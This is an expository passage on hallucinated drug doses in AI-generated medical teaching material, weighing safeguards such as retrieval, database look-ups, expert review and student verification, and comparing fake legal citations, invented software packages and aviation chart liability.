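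Never-skilling could make mis-skilling more likely. Students who have calculated many children's doses by hand learn roughly how many millilitres a toddler should receive, and may hesitate when a chatbot suggests ten times as much. They may never learn this if they have always asked for the answer. The experiments on wrong advice support part of this argument, because people with less experience were more easily misled, but they don't show that using AI prevents anyone from gaining experience.

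*Creating AI literate doctors* (2026), a training session for supervisors of future general practitioners, lists never-skilling as a risk and reports that more than 60% of trainees in one regional pilot were already using general-purpose AI informally. *Flight rules for clinical AI* considers never-skilling and mis-skilling more fundamental concerns than deskilling for younger clinicians, and suggests that trainees should perhaps acquire basic competence before using AI in clinical care.

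Eight of the 15 London students said they relied too much on ChatGPT, and one compared it to an addiction. However, *When AI Becomes the First Consultant*, which brings together surveys from several countries, warns against treating frequent use or positive attitudes as evidence of dependence or poorer clinical reasoning.

Evidence that AI can impair learning comes from school mathematics. The Hechinger Report describes a study, "Generative AI Can Harm Learning", whose researchers thought students were using ChatGPT as a "crutch". Students often just asked for the answer. ChatGPT solved only about half of the problems correctly, so its errors may also have affected learning.

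The closest evidence from medicine concerns deskilling. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Seasonal changes or differences between patients might explain some of the fall, and the study doesn't show that any loss of skill was permanent. It also provides little evidence about trainees, who have yet to acquire the skill.

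Keeping AI away from beginners would have a drawback, because students who start out weak may gain the most from help. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* discusses the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a beginner becomes redundant or disruptive once the learner knows more. On this account, a beginner may need explanations, while a more advanced student should work through a case before seeing the AI's answer. The same student can also be advanced in one area and a beginner in another.

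To measure never-skilling directly, researchers would have to compare doctors who trained with AI and doctors who trained without it, with both groups working unaided. They may soon have difficulty finding enough people for the second group, since 99.7% of respondents in Sajjad and colleagues' survey already used AI.

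## Whether sources, look-ups and supervision remove the danger

Students who already use chatbots will probably keep using them, so the safeguards around the model matter a great deal. Developers can make the model answer from trusted documents, or have ordinary software copy the dose from a drug database. Teachers can review generated material before a class sees it, train students to check answers, and examine them without AI. Each of these safeguards stops some false doses but misses others.

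### How retrieval produces an answer

To set up retrieval, a developer first collects suitable texts, such as guidelines and journal articles, and splits them into short passages. The table follows the adrenaline question through a typical system and gives a made-up example of an error at each step.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model turns the student's question into search terms | It leaves out "anaphylaxis" and searches for "adrenaline dose adult" |
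| Search | Software ranks the passages by shared words, similar meaning or both | A passage on cardiac arrest comes first |
| Passages | The software adds the top few passages to the model's input | The dose is in one passage and the route in the next, which the model never receives |
| Answer | The model writes a reply token by token | The passage gives 0.5 mg, but the model writes 1 mg |
| Citation | The model attaches a source to each statement | The link opens a real guideline that does not contain the statement |

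The passages help by changing which words the model is likely to write next. Once the input contains "give 0.5 mg into the thigh muscle", the model is much more likely to continue with 0.5 mg than with 1 mg. The benefit should be largest for facts that were rare or missing in the training text. Developers can also add a new guideline without retraining the model, as Basu and Huynh (2026) point out in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review.

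### Real sources, wrong answers

Search can fail on the subjects where it would help a model most. Basu and Huynh report that retrieval systems have trouble finding relevant information on rare conditions, which training text probably also covers thinly. A search can also miss one side of a debate. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* warns that the reader then gets a clean, confident answer to a question on which experts disagree.

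A model may also find the right information and fail to use it. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini models, with browsing switched on, multiple-choice questions whose formerly correct answer was a drug that has since left the market. The manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib in 2004 because of risks to the heart and circulation. ChatGPT-5.3 still chose it for osteoarthritis, although its search results mentioned the withdrawal. These are single conversations, so they give no error rate, and the multiple-choice format pushes a model to pick an option. But a student working through an old question bank would ask questions in the same format.

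The third problem is a citation that does not support the claim. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a test of five models on 1,200 medical questions. The best of them, GPT-4 with web search, left about 30% of its statements unsupported by any source it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. In one answer it recommended 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction, and cited a source that covered only biphasic machines. The figure is a standard setting for monophasic machines, so the statement was not false, but a student who opened the source could not have confirmed it there.

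Those models are now old, and invented references have become much rarer in tools that use retrieval. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that a clinical search tool returned for 150 questions. They confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. By contrast, most answers produced without search tools in Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontic study contained a citation that database searches could not find.

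Lotan and colleagues did not check whether the references supported the answers. A systematic review of 11 studies of the same tool, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, also found no invented citations, but it did find errors of interpretation where the citations were accurate. Retrieval seems to have dealt with invented references, which a student can expose with one search. A real reference that does not support the answer is harder to catch because someone has to read it.

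### The OpenEvidence case

OpenEvidence answers clinical questions with summaries of medical literature and is free for health professionals. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) summarises a study of more than 270 million queries that over 950,000 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Residents, fellows and other early-career physicians used it more often than those with over ten years in practice. About half the queries concerned a decision about a particular patient, and other purposes included general knowledge and teaching material. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the tool bases every response on peer-reviewed literature and lets readers trace it to the original text.

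Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and published the results in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. Smith (2026), in *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, reports that the tool made errors in dosing recommendations for a heart medication, and that the study's errors included a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from health librarians in Wisconsin, adds that earlier studies had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarises its sources.

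A reader can compare a dose with a formulary in a minute or two. The miscarriage answer takes longer to check, because the reader must open the studies and see whether they cover the same situation and treatment. For example, doctors use misoprostol after some miscarriages, but also to induce labour and to prevent stomach ulcers, at very different doses, so a sound study of one use can mislead a reader about another.

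A few chosen questions can prove that such errors occur but not how often. OpenEvidence has done better in other small tests. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes one on long-acting antipsychotic injections, in which OpenEvidence was 95% accurate and ChatGPT 40%. OpenEvidence gave one wrong answer, which implies about 20 questions, so its true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. Most of the errors across the four tools tested concerned what to do after a missed dose, another case of a known drug in a less familiar situation. In a second study, pharmacists graded answers to 30 drug questions, each on a 25-point scale. OpenEvidence averaged 17.8 and ChatGPT 15.7, both significantly below the answers that pharmacists had written.

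In another study, researchers at NYU Langone Health found that OpenEvidence and a rival clinical tool did worse than general models on three sets of clinical questions, as Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* In its most public defence, OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and irreparable methodological flaws, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. The NYU result also contrasts with NOHARM, where the four clinical tools with retrieval had the lowest rates of potential severe harm. Spichak, a correspondent for the journal publisher JMIR, notes that there are few independent evaluations of either kind of model.

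Daniel Nadler, the founder of OpenEvidence, told an interviewer that the product is "not an oracle, it's a tool", in a story carried by the Miami Herald. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, report that he has also called it a search engine and not an "answer engine". This is reasonable advice, but a search engine leaves the reading to the user, while OpenEvidence writes a summary that many users will read instead of the sources. Earlier in 2026 the company added grades from A to D for the strength of the evidence behind an answer. The grades don't remove the risk of relying on the summary, because a model can misquote the dose from an excellent trial.

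### Copying the dose from a database

For doses, using a drug database is safer than retrieving passages of text. The database stores each dose in a record with fields for the drug, the indication (the condition being treated), the route and the patient's age or weight. The model fills in a request, such as adrenaline for anaphylaxis in an adult, and an ordinary program finds the matching record and returns the dose, 500 micrograms injected into muscle. In the safest design, the program displays that dose directly, so the model cannot change it.

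*Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a scoping review, describes a study in which ChatGPT-4, now long out of date, assessed the safety of drugs for patients with kidney disease. Its answers matched Micromedex, a drug reference, 81.4% of the time. Software that displayed a copy of the Micromedex entry instead of generating an answer would match every time, provided it opened the right entry.

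The model still has to open the right entry, as the next table shows. The correct answers are 0.5 mg of adrenaline injected into muscle for an adult with anaphylaxis, and a regular dose of 180 mg of paracetamol for a 12 kg child.

| Mistake in the request | What the program copies or calculates |
|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest instead of anaphylaxis | 1 mg of adrenaline into a vein |
| A weight of 26 kg instead of 12 kg | 390 mg of paracetamol |
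| Starting dose instead of regular dose | 360 mg of paracetamol |

Each result is copied or calculated correctly but is wrong for the patient. A student may trust it more than ordinary generated text because it comes from a formulary. The product can reduce this risk by displaying the whole request next to the dose. A student who asked about anaphylaxis and sees "cardiac arrest" above the figure has a fair chance of noticing the error, even without knowing either dose.

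The database must also contain the answer. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* describes a hospital system that combined a model with a database built from package inserts. With the system's help, pharmacists' accuracy rose from 82.6% to 97.2%, and they caught 98% of problem prescriptions, up from 55%. The model still gave some wrong dosing advice, so the database did not prevent every fabrication. The researchers suggest that richer references could cover more doses and indications. The pharmacists made the final decision on every prescription and could reject bad advice, which a second-year student might not be able to do.

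### Adding an automatic check

Software can also check an answer after the model has written it. Osama and colleagues built a system in which a single model proposes a drug, extracts the drug's name and searches the web for a ban or withdrawal. If it finds one, it tries again, and after three failed retries it declines to recommend anything. In tests on 103 multiple-choice questions with five openly available models, the system cut the rate of unsafe recommendations by about 53%.

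The dataset makes the system look somewhat better than it is. In every question the expected answer was a problem drug, and the researchers treated refusal as the ideal result, so a program that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the check would reject a good drug. Some of the drugs had only a boxed warning, the strongest kind of US safety warning, and doctors still prescribe many drugs that carry one. Because the check looks for banned drugs, it would also pass a tenfold overdose of a permitted one.

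Companies have begun to sell tools that check doses. In October 2026 Doximity, a US company that makes AI tools for clinicians, announced that its dose verification tool had outperformed general models, as Hughes (2026) reports in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*. The research is Doximity's own and supports a product it sells. Still, comparing doses with known values addresses the right problem. General web checks, like the one in the rubric study, flag too many correct doses to be very useful.

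### What the systematic review found

Basu and Huynh reviewed 44 studies of ways to reduce hallucinations in health care, published between January 2019 and April 2025. The ranges below are the reductions these studies reported.

| Safeguard | Reported reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 30–50% |
| Knowledge graphs (databases of linked medical facts) | 25–45% |
| Models that check their own answers | 20–35% |
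| Specialised training | 15–25% |
| Experts who review the output | 85–95% |

Suppose 20 of every 100 answers contain a hallucination. Retrieval would reduce that to between 10 and 14, and expert review would then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2.1. Basu and Huynh find that combinations generally work better than single methods.

This calculation is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that experts catch the same share of errors with or without retrieval. Retrieval removes many of the cruder inventions, but the errors that remain often come with a real citation, and a tired reviewer is more likely to miss those.

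The ranges are also rough. The studies measured different things, so Basu and Huynh did not combine them statistically. They rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality. Seven of the 44 were themselves systematic reviews, and only five concerned medical education. The figures support ranking expert review well ahead of the technical methods, but they are too rough to predict how many false doses will remain in a set of lecture notes.

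### Experts who review teaching material

Expert review works when the reviewer knows more than the reader and checks the right details. Reviewers should compare the drug, indication, dose, route, frequency and daily maximum with a formulary entry. It isn't enough for the text to sound right or for the number to appear somewhere in the reference, as 30 mg/kg does for paracetamol.

It also helps if the reviewer works out the answer before seeing the model's, which the clinician in the NHS medication study did not do. For a quiz, a colleague could answer the questions without the key and then compare. Any answers that differ from the key would need a second look, though two colleagues who share a false belief will still agree.

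Supervisors can't review private conversations with a chatbot, and many students may get most of their generated text that way. In the two cases of harm that Osama and colleagues cite, no professional checked the AI's answer before the patient acted on it either. One patient developed bromide poisoning after following instructions from ChatGPT. The other, a kidney-transplant patient in India, stopped taking antibiotics after a misleading AI answer, which contributed to the loss of the organ.

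### Teaching students to verify

When no expert reviews a model's output before it reaches the student, the student has to check it. Some courses now teach this skill. In CU Anschutz's *OpenEvidence a sledgehammer in the AI toolbox*, a continuing-education programme for pharmacists in Colorado, participants put clinical questions to OpenEvidence and evaluate the responses.

Sensible Medicine offers clinicians some simple checks. One is to look at the dates of the citations, since an answer that relies on papers from 2011 and nothing recent may be out of date. Another is to be suspicious of an unhedged answer on a subject the reader knows is contested. Beginners can use the first check straight away, but the second protects experienced clinicians much better than students because it requires the reader to know about the controversy already.

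A procedure for checking doses can rely less on the student's judgement. The student opens the formulary, finds the entry for the same drug, indication and type of patient, and compares every part of the instruction with it. This catches an invented dose even if the student doesn't know the right dose. It misses errors in the question itself, such as a wrong diagnosis, because the student will look up the wrong entry and find that the instruction matches.

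Training alone probably won't be enough, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. Teachers may get further by making the check part of the assignment, for example by requiring students to hand in the formulary entry with each dose, so that they have to look it up even when they feel confident.

### Exams without AI and institutional rules

An exam without AI shows what students can do on their own, which matters in emergencies and for anyone who will later check a colleague's prescription. It can also expose a false belief while a teacher can still correct it. Asking students to write the dose and show their working is better for this than multiple choice, where a student who half remembers a wrong dose may recognise the right one in the list.

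An exam tests only a sample of what students know. If a course covers 400 doses and the exam tests 40 of them, a student who has learned one wrong dose has a 10% chance of being tested on it. The answer key needs the most careful review.

Schools can turn these safeguards into rules. Basu and Huynh note that international guidance now treats unreliable output from generative AI as an issue of patient safety and accountability, but students need more specific guidance. Mount Sinai's *OpenEvidence as Learning Tool*, a medical library guide, calls OpenEvidence "one source" and "an experimental learning tool". DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*, which includes advice for trainees, recommends judging each function separately because the literature search and billing-code feature are not equally reliable.

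Neither piece of advice makes clear who is responsible when a wrong dose reaches a class. A stricter rule would require every dose in teaching material to be listed with its formulary entry, the date and the name of the person who checked it. Anyone could see whether a lecturer had followed that rule. If someone later found an error, the school would know which other material to recheck and which students to tell.

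### The cost of checking

Checking takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using a model. How much time is left depends on how much of the text someone checks. Suppose a model saves a lecturer 30 minutes in writing a case that contains 20 factual statements, four of them doses, and that each statement takes two minutes to verify. Checking only the doses takes eight minutes, so the lecturer still saves 22. Checking everything takes 40 minutes, so writing the case from scratch would have been faster.

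Selective checking therefore makes sense, but the 16 statements that nobody checks could include an invented contraindication or leave out a necessary blood test. At a minimum, the lecturer should also check any instruction that someone could carry out on a patient, such as stopping a drug suddenly, even if it contains no number.

Having the lecturer check once for everyone also takes much less time. If 200 students each spent eight minutes checking the four doses in the same case, they would spend almost 27 hours in total. The lecturer could do it in eight minutes, and probably better.

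The prescription study is the best evidence that a model can save time even when its output has to be checked. Pharmacists averaged 2.33 minutes per prescription when working alone and 1.12 minutes with the model and database, and their accuracy improved. They already knew how to judge most of the warnings, so a student would probably save less time.

Links to sources can save time on difficult questions. Common Sense Family Doctor cites a 2022 study of generalist physicians in which 32% of clinical questions took more than five minutes to answer with online resources. A tool that links directly to the right paragraph could cut most of that time, if the reader can open it. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who could not assess OpenEvidence's sources because access required the identification number that US health providers hold.

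Asking a chatbot for a single dose saves a student no work, because the student has to check the answer in the formulary, which already contains the dose.

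## How law, aviation and software treat plausible but false information

A dose is easy to check, but someone needs a reason to check it. Lawyers, programmers and pilots also depend on information that can seem right and be false, and they check it in very different ways. Their fields differ in how quickly people find false information, who looks for it, what happens if everyone misses it, and who is liable for the damage.

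### Invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A citation gives the parties, the court and the place of publication in a fixed format, which a language model can imitate to cite a decision that does not exist.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The lawyers used ChatGPT because they had trouble finding precedents through their limited research subscription. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the other side and the court challenged the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. A student makes the same mistake by asking a chatbot to confirm a dose that it supplied.

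In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them partly because they defended the false cases after the challenge instead of withdrawing them.

Charlotin's database listed 129 cases around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The legal technology company Vaquill reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Charlotin therefore added about five cases a day between May and October 2026.

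These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so inventions that nobody noticed are missing. Some of the growth may also come from courts checking filings more carefully.

Penalties for lawyers' AI errors vary widely. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

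A New York lawyer who filed false citations lost the whole case as a sanction and had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, as Law360 reports in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. New Mexico's highest court fined another lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

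Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite the hallucinations, because they are right on the merits. Health material can likewise give a correct dose with an invented reference.

### Why opponents find them

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check citations, since exposing a false one helps their client. They can search the same records as the judge, and a search takes a minute or two. If a supposedly published decision appears in none of them, it almost certainly doesn't exist.

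The judge also has reason to check citations, because a ruling that relied on an invented case would be open to appeal. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that filings citing invented cases waste the court's time and may damage the reputation of judges falsely named as authors.

An opponent may also catch a real case that the filing describes wrongly, which is harder because someone has to read the decision. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants reported that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI and filed a correction the next day, but the defendants noticed that it only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions in place.

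Retrieval has not removed this kind of error from legal research. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which leading AI legal tools that use retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. It also describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, so checking only that a case exists is not enough.

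The system is weaker when nobody opposes a motion or the opponent has no lawyer. These cases are closer to that of a student alone with a chatbot.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers build software from packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish in public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes code, it often includes an instruction to install a package, and sometimes the package does not exist.

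*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) examined 576,000 code samples produced by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. They invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The open model did about as well as the commercial ones, so the worst rates have fallen sharply. But the lowest rate is no better than that of the best 2024 model, GPT-4 Turbo, which was also 3.6%.

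Churilov's earlier figures were about a quarter higher, largely because the first check had counted some correct package names as invented. Python code can use a different name for a package than the registry does. Even a simple check against a list can reject correct answers if the list records something slightly different.

An invented package usually causes little trouble. The installation fails because the registry has no such package, and the programmer looks for another. This takes seconds and requires no expertise or suspicion. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a registry look-up as the easiest safeguard and a "not found" reply as conclusive.

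An invented package name becomes a security risk if someone has registered it. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can therefore publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent, which security researchers call slopsquatting. When a programmer tries to install the package, the installation succeeds and the code runs on their computer.

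So far it seems uncommon. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may be harmless, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed it.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so asking a second model would not reliably expose them. More than half differ from a real package's name by one character, which makes them easy to miss.

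A pharmacist who searches for an invented drug name will find nothing to dispense, just as a search for a missing software package finds nothing to install. An invented dose of a real drug is more like a package that an attacker has registered, because it can be used without producing an error, and an oral syringe can hold 360 mg of paracetamol as easily as 180 mg.

### From the regulator to the cockpit

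A pilot landing in cloud cannot see the ground and relies on a chart for the route and the minimum safe altitudes. In the United States, specialists at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design the approach procedures and record them on a standard form. Government and private cartographers turn the form into charts, as the Claims Court explained in *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*.

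Several controls apply to the data between the form and the cockpit. For government departure charts, the Interagency Air Committee's *Graphic Instrument Departure Procedure (DP) Charts* (2026) sets specifications that cartographers must follow "without deviation". Jeppesen, a large private chart maker, told its staff to check the FAA's data for consistency, completeness and accuracy. In a licence agreement, Jeppesen promises new data every two weeks and tells customers to contact it if an update doesn't arrive.

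Errors still get through, so aviation also has ways to correct them after publication. In 2003, Garmin's *Jeppesen NavData Alert* told pilots to stop using faulty airspace boundaries and consult other publications, such as paper charts, until further notice. The FAA holds regular meetings on charting and keeps a numbered list of open issues.

Checks on aviation charts have gaps. After TWA Flight 514 crashed in 1974, US accident investigators noted that the FAA had no formal programme for reviewing Jeppesen's charts. Flying magazine describes an error that stayed on a government chart for Leesburg through four publication cycles. Jeppesen's chart never had the error, probably because the company prepared its charts by a separate process. Comparing two independently prepared charts can expose a drawing error, but not a fault in the FAA's original procedure, because both charts will repeat it.

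### Why a chart is a product

Three lawsuits against Jeppesen concerned different kinds of false or missing information. The table draws on the Claims Court's account, a California appeals court's decision in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985), and a case summary by LexPlug.

| Crash | Problem with the chart | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Near Adirondack Airport, New York, 1972 | It left out the highest hill nearby and marked a lower one | Everyone on board |
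| Near Cold Bay, Alaska, 1973 | It set no minimum altitude for the route leading to the approach | Six |
| Martinsburg | It showed a radio beam for guiding descent that the airport did not have | Three |

Of the three errors, the Martinsburg beam is the closest to a fabrication, and the other two are omissions. Near Adirondack Airport, the aircraft was flying at about 2,140 feet, high enough to clear the 1,991-foot hill on the chart, but it hit a 2,257-foot hill that the chart did not show.

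The Alaskan crash led to *Brocklesby v. United States*. An FAA specialist had included a route with an 8,000-foot minimum altitude, but a superior deleted it before publication. The aircraft hit a mountain while flying at 3,500 feet. One expert witness called Jeppesen's chart good but "incomplete". Jeppesen argued that it had accurately republished a government procedure, but a jury awarded $11.63 million against the company.

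The Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected that defence in 1985. It held that the chart was a product and that strict liability applied, so an injured person has to prove that a defect caused harm but does not have to prove carelessness. A legal blog post, *Spatial Products* (2008), quotes the main reasons. Jeppesen had turned the FAA's text into a graphic and presented the graphic as containing all the necessary information. Jeppesen's manual also required staff to research each procedure, so the company had a way to detect errors and ask for corrections.

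Mass production was another reason. A judge in a different case against Jeppesen, in an opinion reproduced by Casemine, observed that a faulty landing chart can endanger far more people than an airline's mistake, which endangers one aircraft at a time. Similarly, an exam answer key with a false dose can endanger far more people than one bad chatbot answer.

Strict liability can change the outcome of a case. In *Fluor*, the jury found that Jeppesen had not been negligent and blamed the flight crew entirely. The appeals court still sent the case back, because the jury should have been allowed to consider whether the chart itself was defective. Federal regulations in the eCFR now set out how the government can compensate a publisher that is liable for accurately charting a defective FAA procedure.

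### Why a textbook is not

American courts have treated books very differently. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co* (1988), a nursing student consulted a nursing textbook about constipation, gave herself a hydrogen peroxide enema and was injured. She claimed that the book recommended the wrong treatment and did not warn of the risks.

The federal court in Maryland ruled for the publisher. Lippincott had edited the text for clarity and organisation but had not checked its medical accuracy or asked outside experts to do so. The court concluded that the publisher had taken no responsibility for the content. It left open whether an author could be liable, which would depend on factors such as the intended audience and how foreseeable the harm was.

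The Ninth Circuit explained the distinction between aeronautical charts and books in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had chosen using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The judges compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. They feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from writing, and held that publishers have no duty to investigate the accuracy of their books. They also cited a case in which the publisher of the *Physician's Desk Reference*, a drug reference for doctors, was not liable for omitting a drug warning.

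These rulings give publishers a reason not to check their content. Jeppesen's checking procedures counted against it in court, while Lippincott benefited from having checked nothing. The judges in *Winter* accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check, and cited a magazine that was liable because it had given a product its seal of approval. A company that advertises verified doses might therefore take on more legal risk than one that tells users to check everything themselves.

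Language models don't fit neatly into either category, because the same assistant can do the work of both in one answer. A tool that calculates a dose for a particular child resembles a compass, and the *Winter* judges suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might count as a product. A chatbot's explanation of how paracetamol works is more like a textbook. All these decisions came decades before ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide to how a US court would treat a false dose from a model.

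### The four points compared

The health education entries are based on a case in which a student has learned a false dose from generated material, and the software entries are based on an invented package name.

| | Law | Software | Aviation | Health education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the error comes to light | Usually when the other side reads the filing | Within seconds, unless someone has registered the name | At a routine check, or after a crash | At an exam, on a ward or never |
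| Who checks | The opponent and the judge | The registry, automatically | The FAA, the chart maker and pilots | A lecturer, a colleague or the student |
| Cost of a miss | An unfair ruling and wasted fees | Malicious code on a computer | A crash | Harm to a patient, perhaps years later |
| Who is liable | The lawyer who filed it | Unclear; the loss usually falls first on whoever installed the package | The chart maker, sometimes with government compensation | Publishers usually not, authors unsettled; clinicians answer for the doses they give |

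### What schools can borrow

The most useful idea from law is to involve people who gain by finding an error. In the paracetamol example, students who wrote the correct dose of 15 mg/kg lost a mark because the answer key was wrong, so they gain by finding the error. If the school publishes the key with its sources and lets students appeal, they also have the evidence to expose it. Students who learned the false dose from the same course will not object, so appeals can't replace a check before the exam.

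Penalties alone seem less promising. The number of cases in Charlotin's database rose about seventeenfold in under 17 months, even though judges had been fining lawyers since 2023. The fines may have prevented many more cases, but they didn't get everyone to check.

Software could provide an easy first check by looking up every drug name and reference in a lecturer's draft and flagging those that do not exist, even when nobody suspects an error. It would catch an invented drug but not a wrong dose of a real one.

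Schools could borrow dated editions and correction notices from aviation. Lecture slides can circulate for years after the guidance behind them has changed. A generated case could carry a review date and the version of the guideline it relies on. A lecturer who found an error could tell everyone who had received the case. As with the two Leesburg charts, it would also help if a colleague worked out the doses from the formulary without seeing the generated draft.

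### Where the comparison breaks down

A cartographer can print a single height for a hill because it is the same for every pilot. The right dose of a drug depends on the patient's weight, kidney function, other medicines and the reason for treatment, so a school cannot make a dose safe simply by printing one approved figure. A formulary covers much of this variation, but someone still has to match the patient to the right entry.

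There is also no set point at which a student's belief must be tested. A lawyer has to file the brief and a programmer has to install the package, but a student may remember a wrong dose for years before prescribing the drug. Hospital checks may catch the error then. If they don't, the doctor may not discover it from the patient's outcome either, because many patients recover despite a wrong dose and some get worse despite the right one.

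Suppose that 90% of patients do well on the correct dose of a drug and 85% do well on a wrong one. A trial would need about 680 patients on each dose to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A doctor who gave the wrong dose to 20 such patients a year would take 34 years to treat 680, and would still have no patients on the correct dose for comparison.
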